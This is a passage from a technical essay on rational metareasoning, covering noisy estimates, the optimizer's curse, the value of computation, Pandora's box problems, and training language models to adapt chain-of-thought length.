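One objection is that Alice and Bob could have read each other's work and corrected their estimates. That would have solved their problem. But someone who compares a health programme with an education programme in a poor country might produce two estimates that share no steps. Both estimates still depend on how societies there develop and on what happens in the long run, so their errors are related in ways that are hard to state. Correcting for this could be complicated, and each correction might call for another. Only a logically omniscient agent could be sure it had finished. Any other agent's beliefs don't use all the information it has, so even if they are well calibrated,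 that isn't enough to show that comparing separate estimates is the best procedure.

A second objection is that the trouble comes from using two people. Christiano replies that he gets different answers when he estimates the same thing twice without remembering the first attempt, and that his separate estimates of A and B rarely add up to his estimate of A + B. As evidence, a commenter cited a 2008 study in which the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same trivia question twice, three weeks apart. Averaging one person's two answers improved accuracy a third as much as averaging two people's answers. The commenter inferred that about two thirds of a person's individual error is stable and one third varies between occasions, though the proportions probably depend on the question.

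If those proportions applied to the earlier example with standard deviations of 10, having one person make both estimates would give the errors a correlation of 2/3. The chance of picking the better option would rise from 56 to about 60 percent. This improvement is small, which supports Christiano's reply.

The third objection is that real estimates seldom factor so neatly. Christiano thinks people can factor them further than they usually do. Anyone comparing two health programmes will separate how much each improves health from how much health matters. They can then ask which programme reaches more people and which does more per person, and assume the less important differences cancel out. This is plausible for two health programmes, but for comparing a health programme with an education programme, he only suggests that analogies between the two estimates might remove some of the uncertainty.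 He says he doesn't know how large the problem is in practice.

Comparisons can also be used to estimate values. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers asking specialists how many times more valuable one piece of research is than another, because this is more concrete than asking what either is worth. For instance, they might compare Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* with a book on intelligent design. If A is worth three times B and B is worth twice C, then A is worth six times C, and fixing the value of any one of them determines the other two. The answers can conflict, since the same specialist may say that A is worth ten times C when asked directly. But this conflict is visible, whereas Alice and Bob could not notice theirs from the two totals.

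### Leaving terms out

Christiano had often heard, and dismissed, the advice to ignore estimates whose error bars are too wide. In his post, he suggests that this advice may sometimes be right, and that even a crude rule such as "do the cheapest thing" can beat comparing independent estimates. Part of the discussion under the post was about when an agent should leave something out.

One commenter proposed dropping any term of a sum that is probably close to zero but that the agent can measure only very noisily. Others replied that the agent should keep the term and shrink it. Suppose the term's true value is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. Using the measurement at face value adds 9 to the variance of the agent's error, dropping the term adds 1, and multiplying the measurement by 1/10, the factor that minimizes the error,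 adds 0.9. Shrinking is therefore best, but it barely improves on dropping the term. A further comment pointed out that an agent with limited computing power would do better to drop the term and spend the time on something else. Both sides were right about their own case, since the measurement is worth using once the agent has it but may not be worth the time it takes to make.

Another commenter raised the more serious problem that the agent may have come to consider a term *because* of its value. When a sum ideally has a vast number of terms, the agent can only sample them, and the sample may be far from random. Suppose there are ten considerations in favour of a product and ten against, each weighing 1, so the true total is zero. A salesman who gains from the sale mentions five of those in favour. All five are true and belong in the sum, but a customer who adds them up gets 5, while one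 who ignores the salesman stays at the correct total of zero.

Christiano answered that everyone agrees an agent should correct for a bias it knows about, and asked how it could otherwise know to throw out a term. It could be sceptical in general and prefer simple estimates wherever there is a lot of room for bias, but he regarded that as part of ordinary estimation, not an alternative to it. His answer is correct in principle. If the customer knows that the salesman would have found five good points for any product, she learns nothing from hearing five and can leave her estimate unchanged. The commenter was worried about cases where a term's value and its selection are strongly connected but the agent doesn't know exactly how strongly, so it cannot calculate the correction. Ignoring the term is then an approximation that takes little computation.

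How much bias distorts a comparison depends on whether both options get the same treatment. If two equally skilled salesmen each present five points in favor of their own product, their biases roughly cancel. If only one product has a salesman, the customer is comparing estimates with very different errors. An agent can create the same imbalance by searching hard for the benefits of the option it thought of first.

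The same commenter complained that people treat any feeling of likelihood as a probability, without checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 500 far-fetched scenarios, only one of which can happen, has assigned a total of 500 percent. Christiano doubted that good choices require this consistency, as long as the numbers are the agent's best available guesses. For comparisons, he has a point when both options depend on equally inflated numbers, but if only one depends on a far-fetched scenario, its inflated probability distorts the estimated difference between them.

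### The highest estimate is usually too high

With more than two options, another error appears even if every estimate is right on average and nobody has selected the evidence. An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, so it should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proposed a correction.

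The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The excess grows with the number of options, to about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

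The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. If one is far better than the rest, it wins whether its error is positive or negative, so we learn little about the error from its winning. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figures for this case after finding a mistake in the simulation, but the pattern remained.

If all ten options are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate. It only overestimates what it will get. But that mistake can cause a loss when the agent compares the winner with something whose value it knows. Suppose the ten options are worth nothing and the agent can take a sure payment of 1 instead. At least one of the ten estimates exceeds 1 in 82 percent of cases, and each time the agent gives up the payment for an option worth zero.

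The agent also loses when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose nine of the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth has a standard deviation of 3. If the options are equally good, the tenth should win 10 percent of the time. It wins about 31 percent of the time, because winning takes a large positive error and the tenth estimate is the most likely to have one. Even if the tenth option is somewhat worse than the others, it will still win far too often. An agent that compares many plans this way therefore tends to choose plans whose value it estimates least accurately.

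Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent expected before it made the estimate. Suppose that the values of options of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t, which is the agent's prior, and that an estimate X has an error with standard deviation s. The best guess at the true value is then

m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (X − m).

The agent mostly trusts its estimate when s is small, because the fraction is close to 1, and stays close to m when s is large. In an example with m = 50 and t = 10, option A has an estimate of 62 with an error of 5, so its fraction is 100/125 = 0.8 and its corrected value is 50 + 0.8 × 12 = 59.6. Option B has a higher estimate, 70, but its error is 20. Its fraction is 100/500 = 0.2 and its corrected value is 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 54, so the agent should choose A.

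The correction also removes the disappointment. Suppose ten options have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, but the option it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average. Shrinking halves every estimate, so the agent expects 1.09 and the order of the options stays the same. The correction changes the agent's choice only when the options have different error distributions or priors.

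All this depends on having a reasonable prior. An agent with many options can derive one from its estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 125 and the agent knows that errors account for 25 of it, the true values must have a variance of about 100. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that both Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one from a year later use it. A wrong prior also does harm. If a few options are hundreds of times better than the rest, an agent that fits a bell curve to the ordinary ones will dismiss the evidence for an exceptional one as noise.

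Sharing errors helps here too. If the errors of ten equal options have a correlation of 0.99, most of each error raises or lowers all ten estimates together and doesn't affect which one is highest. The gap between the highest estimate and the average of the ten falls from 1.54 to about 0.15. The agent will still be wrong about what the options are worth, but choosing the highest estimate adds little to that error.

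### Deciding from one sample

Noisy estimates are less harmful than these examples suggest if the agent makes many decisions and each one takes time. Psychologists have found that people often behave as though they based a decision on only one or a few samples from the probability distribution that their evidence supports. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found that making many quick decisions from very few samples can be the best policy in the long run, under reasonable assumptions about how much time each sample takes.

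The simplest case is a question with two possible answers. Given the agent's evidence, the first is right with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. An agent that could compute p would give the more likely answer. An agent that draws a single sample imagines one way things might be and gives the answer that would be right in that case, so it gives the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The probability that it gives the first answer and is correct is p × p, and the probability that it gives the second and is correct is (1 − p) × (1 − p).

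If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common among the agent's questions, p² and (1 − p)² each average 1/3, so one sample gives the right answer 2/3 of the time. The exact calculation is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, which averages 3/4. Guessing without a sample is right half the time, so one sample gives two thirds of the improvement over guessing that the exact calculation would give.

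One sample does so well because it is least reliable where mistakes matter least. When p is 0.5, neither a sample nor knowing p helps. When p is 0.99, the sample almost always points to the right answer. The gap is largest at p = 0.75, where one sample is right 62.5 percent of the time and the exact calculation is right 75 percent of the time.

Further samples add little. An agent that draws an odd number k of samples and goes with the majority is right with an average probability of

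3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)).

Three samples give the right answer 70 percent of the time, and five give it about 71 percent of the time. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then goes straight on to the next question. If giving an answer takes as long as drawing ten samples, one sample per question earns 0.667/11 = 0.061 per unit of time, and three samples earn 0.7/13 = 0.054. One sample is best as long as giving an answer takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. If the agent loses 1 for a wrong answer, the upper limit drops to 9, because accuracy then matters more relative to speed.

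These figures depend on conditions that many decisions don't meet. The agent must have something useful to do with the time it saves, which it doesn't if it has an hour to make a single important choice. It must also be able to sample quickly from the right distribution, which can be as hard as exact inference when the agent has observed something unlikely. Finally, the two kinds of mistake must be about equally bad.

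The last condition fails when an option's value depends mostly on a rare outcome, because a small sample will usually miss it. Take a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, but an agent that draws five samples has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing the loss. In experiments, people and bees that learn about a gamble by trying it a few times also act as if rare outcomes mattered less than they do.

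The agent can fix this without drawing many more samples if it knows which outcomes are extreme. It draws the extreme outcomes more often than they would occur and gives each of those draws less weight to compensate. In the gamble, it could draw the loss half the time. Each loss then counts as −1,000 × 0.01/0.5 = −20 and each gain as 1 × 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average of the two is −9.01, the correct expected value. With five draws, the agent will refuse the gamble if at least one is a loss, which happens 97 percent of the time.

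*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* uses similar reasoning to argue that a habit psychologists usually treat as a mistake may be a rational use of limited time. People remember extreme events better than ordinary ones, such as a safe drive home, and give the extreme ones more influence on their decisions. The argument works only if people also reduce the weight of the events they recall too easily. In the gamble, an agent that drew the loss half the time and did not adjust the weights would estimate the value at about −500 and turn down the gamble even if the chance of losing were one in a million.

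## Which computation is worth running next, and when should the agent stop?

An agent that answers many quick questions can do well by drawing a single sample for each. Before a larger decision, it can usually run many computations, so it needs a way to choose which to run next and when to stop and act. The standard approach treats each computation as an action that uses time or energy but may lead the agent to choose a better option.

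This approach grew out of Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of information value, which describes how much a decision-maker should pay for information. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), in 1968 James Matheson applied Howard's theory to computation, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control search in chess. Good later coined the term "type II rationality" for agents that take into account the time and other resources they spend deliberating. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) judged his chess procedure nearly practical but far from optimal.

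Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea in the 1980s. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), which Horvitz wrote in 1987, proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the harm of acting on a partial result. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, defined an expected value of computation and applied it to high-stakes medical decisions. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the theory for whole sequences of computations and used it to guide search in an Othello program.

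### The value of one computation

The value of a computation is the expected value of the best option after the agent sees the result, minus the value of the best option now, minus the cost:

VOC = E[max μ′] − max μ − cost.

Here μ stands for the agent's current estimates of the options' expected utilities, and μ′ for its estimates once it has the result. The maximum is over the options.

Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is worth 0 or 8 with equal chance. B is worth 4 on average, so without computing further the agent takes A and gets 5. If it first finds out what B is worth, it takes B half the time and gets 8, and otherwise takes A and gets 5, for an average of 6.5 and a gain of 1.5. If the time spent finding out reduces the payoff by 1, the net gain is 0.5 and the agent should do it. If that time reduces the payoff by 2, the agent should take A at once, although B is the better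 option half the time.

Now suppose B is worth either 1 or 4.9. The agent is still uncertain about B, but it would take A whatever it learned, so finding out B's value is worth nothing and any time spent computing it is wasted. For the same reason, the traveller choosing between the train and the bus didn't need to compute the ferry's chance of sailing. An agent that follows this definition will skip any evaluation that a comparison makes unnecessary.

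Often a result can move an estimate by any amount. Suppose the agent's estimate of B is d below its estimate of A, and a computation will shift the estimate of B by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The gain before costs is

σφ(d/σ) − d[1 − Φ(d/σ)],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. With d = 1 and σ = 1 the gain is 0.083. If the options are twice as far apart it falls to 0.008, and if instead σ doubles it rises to 0.40. So the agent should mostly think about options that are close to the leader and about which a computation could teach it a lot. The same formula applies to computations about A itself, which might turn out to be worth less than B.

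### When looking one step ahead fails

These calculations suggest running the computation with the highest value and stopping when no computation has a positive value. But an agent that values each computation as if it were the last can stop too early.

Let A again be worth 5, and let B be the sum of two parts, each worth 0 or 3 with equal chance. B is worth 3 on average. If the agent learns that one part is worth 3, its estimate of B rises to 4.5, which is still below 5. If it learns that the part is worth 0, the estimate falls to 1.5. Learning only one part can't change the choice, so the simple policy stops without learning either. But if the agent learns both parts, it finds out with probability 1/4 that B is worth 6. Taking B then gains 1 over taking A, so learning both parts gains 0.25 on average.

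The same thing happens in a more practical problem from *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard costs 20, so she should evacuate whenever the chance of a hard hit is above 1/20. She starts with a chance of 1/10 for each city. In their model, one simulation that predicts no serious damage lowers this to 1/20, where staying and evacuating have the same expected loss. A second such simulation lowers it to 1/30, and the expected loss from staying falls to 0.67. Running one simulation therefore gains her nothing, but running two reduces her expected loss by 0.285 per city.

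### Thinking as a decision process of its own

The agent can avoid this mistake by planning its computations as it would plan a series of moves. Hay and colleagues formalise the problem as a metalevel decision process, in which a state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent can stop and receive the expected utility of the option that currently looks best, or it can run another computation, which subtracts c from its utility and leads to a new state with known probabilities.

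For a small problem, the agent can solve the process by working backwards. Take the two-part example with c = 0.05. If the first part turns out to be 3, stopping gives 5. Learning the second part gives 6 or 5 with equal chance, minus 0.05 for the computation, which averages 5.45, so the agent should continue. If the first part turns out to be 0, B can be worth at most 3, so the agent should stop and take A, which is worth 5. Starting to compute is therefore worth ½ × 5.45 + ½ × 5 − 0.05 = 5.175, which is more than the 5 from taking A immediately, so the agent should start.

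Hay and colleagues proved that, for such a process, if the one-step policy would keep computing, so would the best policy, because an agent that may continue computing may also stop after one step. The one-step policy can therefore stop too early but never too late. They also proved that if the one-step policy would stop now and in every state the agent could later reach, stopping now is best.

They used this second fact to limit how long an agent should think in one common case. One option succeeds with a known probability λ. The other has an unknown success rate, and before any simulations every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The best policy then runs at most

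λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations. With λ = 1/2 and a cost of 0.001 per simulation, that is 247.

The expected number of computations is at most the value of learning everything divided by c, but the actual number may have no limit. An agent can therefore be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose the known option succeeds half the time, the other succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and each simulation of the second option costs 0.005. The best policy continues until simulated successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of ending level. About one time in 650, the agent runs at least 18 simulations, at a cost of at least 0.09, even though knowing the success rate for certain would have gained it only 0.083 on average. It should still continue whenever the counts are level, because it cannot recover what it has spent and faces the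 same choice as at the start.

### A shortcut, and how well it works

Working backwards soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible lists of results grows quickly with the number of options and computations. Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise, the blinkered policy. For each option, the agent calculates how much it could gain from any number of computations about that option alone, while its estimates of the others stay fixed. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of options, and the policy is always at least as good as the one-step policy.

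The blinkered policy solves the two-part example, since both parts belong to B. It fails when the agent needs to learn about two options before it would change its choice. Suppose A is worth 4.5 or 5.5 and B is worth 3.9 or 4.9, with equal and independent chances. Learning only A can't change the choice, because A is worth at least 4.5 and B is worth 4.4 on average. Learning only B can't either, because B is worth at most 4.9 and A is worth 5 on average. But one time in four A is worth 4.5 and B is worth 4.9, so learning both gains 0.1 on average.

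Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered policy on problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate, over 1,000 trials and with a wide range of penalties for each simulation. They measured regret, including the penalties for simulations. The blinkered policy did much better than every other policy they tried. When the penalty was small, the one-step policy stopped improving because it soon reached a state in which no single simulation could change the choice.

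Hay and colleagues compared the blinkered policy with other methods, including UCB1, a popular method for bandit problems. In these problems a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and wants to win as much as possible while learning which is best. Every pull of a bad machine loses money, so UCB1 avoids machines that look bad. A simulation, however, takes the same time whether the simulated option does well or badly. An agent that only simulates should sometimes examine an option *because* it looks bad, to check whether dismissing it would be a mistake. Bandit methods also have no rule for stopping, and UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule added.

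Hay and colleagues also tested a related policy in the board game Go, where programs at the time chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and records which moves lead to wins. The usual rule for choosing which line to simulate, called UCT, applies UCB1 at every turn. They modified the program Pachi to choose among its immediate moves by an upper bound on the value of a simulation, and to use UCT only for turns further ahead. The program stopped simulating when the bound fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9-by-9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64 percent of its games against the UCT version. Its advantage was largest for intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were very few, and saving simulations for later helped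 little when there were very many.

### Paying to open boxes

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman found a simple, exact solution to one kind of problem. An agent faces several closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown value. It knows the probability distribution of each prize's value, and the values are independent. It can open any box for a fee to see the prize, and when it stops, it keeps one prize from the boxes it has opened. Weitzman had in mind a firm that must pay to research a technology before adopting it.

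For each box, the agent computes a reservation value s from the fee and the distribution of the prize X:

fee = E[max(X − s, 0)].

Suppose the agent already has a prize worth s. Opening the box helps only if X is larger than s, and then the agent gains X − s. The equation makes the expected gain equal to the fee, so opening only this box has an expected net gain of zero. If the agent has a better prize than s, it should leave the box closed.

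Under Weitzman's rule, the agent opens boxes in order of reservation value, highest first. It stops when its best prize so far is at least as large as the reservation value of every closed box, and keeps that prize. If every reservation value is negative, it opens nothing.

For example, box X contains 0 or 10 with equal chance and costs 1 to open. Its reservation value is 8, since ½ × (10 − 8) = 1. Box Y contains 5 or 7 with equal chance and costs 0.5 to open. Its reservation value is 6, since ½ × (7 − 6) = 0.5. The agent should open X first because X has the higher reservation value, even though X contains 5 on average and Y contains 6. Half the time the agent finds 10 and stops. Otherwise it opens Y and gains 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 on average after the opening cost. Its average total, after all costs, is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5.5 − 1 = 6.75.

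If the agent opens Y first, it should then open X even when Y contains 7, because X's reservation value is 8. Its expected payoff, before subtracting the 0.5 for opening Y, is ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 − 1 = 7.5 if Y contains 7 and 6.5 if Y contains 5. The average is 7, and subtracting the 0.5 leaves 6.5.

A proof by Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl from 2016 explains why no policy can beat the rule. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, use it in their own analysis. The fee equals the average amount by which a prize exceeds its reservation value. The agent would therefore do equally well on average if it opened boxes for free but, for every box it opened, paid back any excess over s, whether or not it kept that prize. On these terms a box is worth at most the smaller of its prize and its reservation value, so no policy can average more than

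E[max min(X, s)],

where the maximum is over the boxes. In the example, the capped prize is 0 or 8 for X and 5 or 6 for Y, and the larger of the two averages ½ × 8 + ½ × 5.5 = 6.75.

An agent that follows Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. If it finds a prize above that box's own reservation value, the prize is also above the reservation values of all the closed boxes, so the agent stops and keeps it. It therefore never gives up a prize that exceeds its box's reservation value. The agent that opened Y first did so one time in four, when it found 7 in Y, which is 1 above the reservation value, and then took the 10 in X. Giving up this excess of 1 a quarter of the time accounts for the difference of 0.25 between 6.75 and 6.5.

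### Taking an option without inspecting it

Weitzman's rule assumes that the agent must open a box before taking it, but an agent deciding what to think about can usually take an option it hasn't analysed, as a student can choose a university without visiting it. In the example, the agent can open X and, if it is empty, take Y unopened, for an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 − 1 = 7, which is better than 6.75. Either prize in Y is better than nothing, so the agent would take Y whatever it contained, and opening it first would be a waste.

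In 2018 the economist Laura Doval showed that this freedom makes the problem much harder. No simple ranking of the boxes is always best, and which of two boxes the agent should open first can depend on what it finds in a third.

Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best option to inspect first depends on the value of a third option. Option C is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, option D is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and the third option has a known value. Each inspection of C or D subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the known option is worth 0, the agent averages 1.05 when it inspects C first and about 1.01 when it inspects D first. If the known option is worth 1, the averages are about 1.14 and 1.20, so the agent should start with D. A rule that scores each option using only that option's own properties would always rank C and D in the same order, so it must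 be wrong in one of the two cases.

Fu and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even if every prize is 0, ½ or 1. They showed that a known hard problem, dividing a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, can be restated as choosing the order in which to open boxes. If every prize is 0 or 1, the best policy is easy to compute.

The best policy is hard to find but has a simple form. The agent follows an ordered list of certain boxes, each of which has a threshold except the last. It opens these boxes in order until a prize reaches its box's threshold, then switches to Weitzman's rule for all the remaining boxes. If no prize reaches its threshold, the agent takes the last box on the list without opening it. In the example, the list is X and then Y. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi, 2022) describes the same structure as two fixed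 orders with at most one switch between them.

An agent that can accept a slightly worse policy can use the better of two simple ones, Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average value without opening it. The better of the two always achieves at least half of the best possible payoff. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, studied policies that settle in advance which boxes the agent would open before taking them. They proved that the best of these policies, which is easy to compute, achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible payoff, and at least 80 percent with two boxes. Beyhaghi later showed for general distributions that the 80 percent guarantee holds for any number of boxes, and no higher guarantee is possible for policies of this type. Both Fu and colleagues and Beyhaghi also found polynomial-time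 methods that come within any fixed margin of the best possible payoff, such as 1 percent.

These guarantees assume that opening a box fully reveals its prize and that the prizes are independent. When a computation gives only a noisy estimate or changes the agent's view of several options at once, as often happens, the agent again faces the general metalevel decision process.

### Choices that come before other choices

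In a game or a long plan, the agent can think again before each later choice. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate why this matters with two rooms. One contains two boxes and the other five, and every box holds an unknown amount of money from the same distribution. The agent enters one room and chooses one box. Both rooms are equally good if it has to choose blindly, but the room with five boxes is better if it can look inside them once it is in the room. For amounts that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a blind pick is worth 50 on average, the best of two boxes about 67, and the best of five about 83.

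Sezener and Dayan call the first kind of figure the static value of a choice, because it is calculated as if the agent will compute nothing more before its later choices. The dynamic value is calculated as if the agent will have resolved all its uncertainty by then. If the agent will run a limited number of further computations, the expected value of the choice lies between the two. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives the example of a chess player who is short of time and avoids a complicated move because she may not be able to work through what follows.

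The agent can't expect further computation to raise its dynamic value for a given move, because that value already allows for everything it might learn. Computing is still useful because the agent cares about the highest of its estimates, which can rise on average even when no single estimate does. If two moves have equal estimates and a computation is equally likely to raise or lower one of them by 2, the higher of the two estimates will rise by 1 on average.

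Sezener used both values to decide which simulations to run in Monte Carlo tree search, and tested the resulting programs on artificial decision trees and peg solitaire. The programs did better than the existing methods or about as well as the best of them. As in the Go experiments, one reason is that UCT is designed to collect high rewards during its simulations, even though those rewards don't count.

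So far each computation has had a fixed cost, but in many situations the cost depends on what happens while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the examples of a drone that has to stay in the air and a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. In this model the agent can improve its plan only while idling, and idling has consequences, such as drifting with the wind. At each step the agent compares the expected total cost of following its current plan with that of idling for one step to think. Finding the best policy for choosing between acting and thinking is harder than the original planning problem, which leads towards an endless regress.

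Lin therefore falls back on one-step lookahead, but repeats the calculation at every step so that the agent can still decide to think later. This works if each step of thinking brings some visible improvement, but it wouldn't help in the two-part example, where the agent would never take the first step. In experiments on several artificial problems, the method did best where controlling thinking well could make a large difference.

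### Learning which computations to run

An agent that faces similar decisions many times can learn from experience which computations are worth running. The benefit of a computation, before costs, is at least the one-step gain and at most the gain from learning everything, and both of these are easier to calculate than the benefit itself. Callaway and colleagues base their learning method on these bounds. Their program estimates the benefit as a weighted average of the two bounds and a third quantity, the gain from learning everything relevant to the particular computation. It then subtracts a multiple of the cost, to allow for later computations. It finds the weights by trying many settings on practice problems.

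In the two-part example, the one-step gain is 0 and the gain from learning everything is 0.25. Suppose the program weights each gain by one half, which gives an estimated benefit of 0.125, and then subtracts 0.075 for 1.5 computations at 0.05 each. The result is 0.05, which is positive, so the program learns the first part. The one-step policy would never do this.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of artificial problem. In the first, the agent only had to decide when to stop gathering evidence about a yes-or-no question. The learned policy came within about 5 percent of the best possible performance at every penalty on computation they tried, and on average did 20 percent better than one-step lookahead.

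In the second problem, the agent could run up to 24 simulations before choosing among two to five options with unknown success rates. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree and could accept a penalty to reveal the rewards along the way. The table gives the average utility after subtracting the penalty for computing, with figures per move for the route problem.

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
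|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step lookahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The best possible score for choosing an option was 0.660, and the learned policy reached 99.1 percent of it. The blinkered policy did slightly better there, but it was not designed for planning, and Callaway and colleagues had to extend it for the route problem. For the smallest trees, where they could compute the best policy, the learned policy reached 98.4 percent of the best policy's score. They also trained a general-purpose deep learning system on the second problem. It scored only 0.58, although it had more than five times as many practice problems as the learned policy. The learned policy did better because it was given the right quantities to combine, while the deep learning system had to learn from scratch.

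Finally, Callaway and colleagues returned to the tornado problem. The manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, and one supercomputer that takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours per simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, even when they counted the time it spent choosing what to simulate. All of these tests gave the program an accurate model of what each computation would reveal. An agent that misjudged how informative its simulations were would misjudge their value, and the tests don't show how much worse its choices would be.

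Software that automatically chooses a machine-learning method for a dataset has the same kind of problem, because it has to train each candidate to find out how good it is. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, point out that some of these tools already control their own search. One begins with methods that worked well on earlier data, and another decides when to stop exploring and re-examine its best candidates. Their impression was that no existing tool controls its search in a provably optimal way.

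### Language models that reason less on easy questions

Language models can often answer a hard question better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, but each extra token (a short unit of text) takes more computation. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) observe that the usual training methods lengthen or shorten chains for all questions, regardless of difficulty, and that some models need the user to set a budget in advance. They used the value of computation to train models to set the length of each chain themselves.

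Their reward for a chain of thought z, given a question x with correct answer y, is

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last is the penalty for computation, with γ set to 0.1. In each round of training, the model generated four chains for each question. The training program scored them, discarded those that scored below the average for that question, and trained the original model on the rest. De Sabbata and colleagues repeated this five times, with up to 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

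They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains that lead to correct answers, whatever their length. They tested two base models from Meta's Llama family, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model wrote an average of 171 tokens per question, against 223 with STaR, and scored 50.1 percent on a rescaled measure of accuracy, against 47.4. The larger model wrote 146 tokens, against 215, and scored 63.5 percent, against 61.9. The reduction in tokens, 23 to 32 percent, is clear, but the gains in accuracy are about as large as the margins of error, so they show mainly that the shorter chains did not reduce accuracy.

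A model could save tokens by writing less on every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions the untrained model could answer without a chain from those it couldn't. All the models wrote less on the easy questions, but training with the new reward widened the difference, and the smaller model's chains were up to 50 percent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones. Meta's instruction-trained versions wrote about 260 to 270 tokens per question and adjusted the length much less.

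Unlike the value of computation, the reward increases when a model only becomes surer of a correct answer it would have given anyway. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 receives a reward of about 0.41 before the deduction for computation. But in the tests the model always gave its most probable answer, which was already correct at 0.6, so the chain's value of computation, as originally defined, was zero. A reward that counted only changes of answer might have shortened the chains further.

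## How should a fixed amount of computing time be divided among the options?

A deadline or budget often fixes how long the agent can compute, so it only has to decide how to divide the time. The value of computation still defines the best division, but calculating that division exactly is usually impractical. Researchers have found simpler rules for several common cases.

### Calculations that the agent can interrupt

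An agent can divide its time freely only if an unfinished calculation is of some use. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that gives an answer whenever the agent interrupts it, and better answers the longer it runs. The agent can also pause and resume it with almost no overhead. Their example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. More analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but when several objects arrive close together, the robot has to divide its time among them.

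To divide the time well, the agent needs to know how quickly each calculation's answer improves with more time. A performance profile gives the quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. For example, a delivery firm might have six minutes of computing time to divide between improving its route and improving its loading plan. The table shows how much money each extra minute spent on either one would save.

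| Task | 1st minute | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loading plan | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both tasks have diminishing returns, meaning that each minute spent on a task saves no more than the previous minute spent on it. The firm can therefore give each minute to whichever task would improve more. It works on the route for one minute, the loading plan for two, the route for one more and the loading plan for the last two, which saves 37. Three minutes on each would save 35. No division can save more than 37, because this one includes the six largest savings in the table. When improvement is continuous, an agent using Dean and Boddy's version of this rule can get as close to the best division as it likes by using small enough slices of time.

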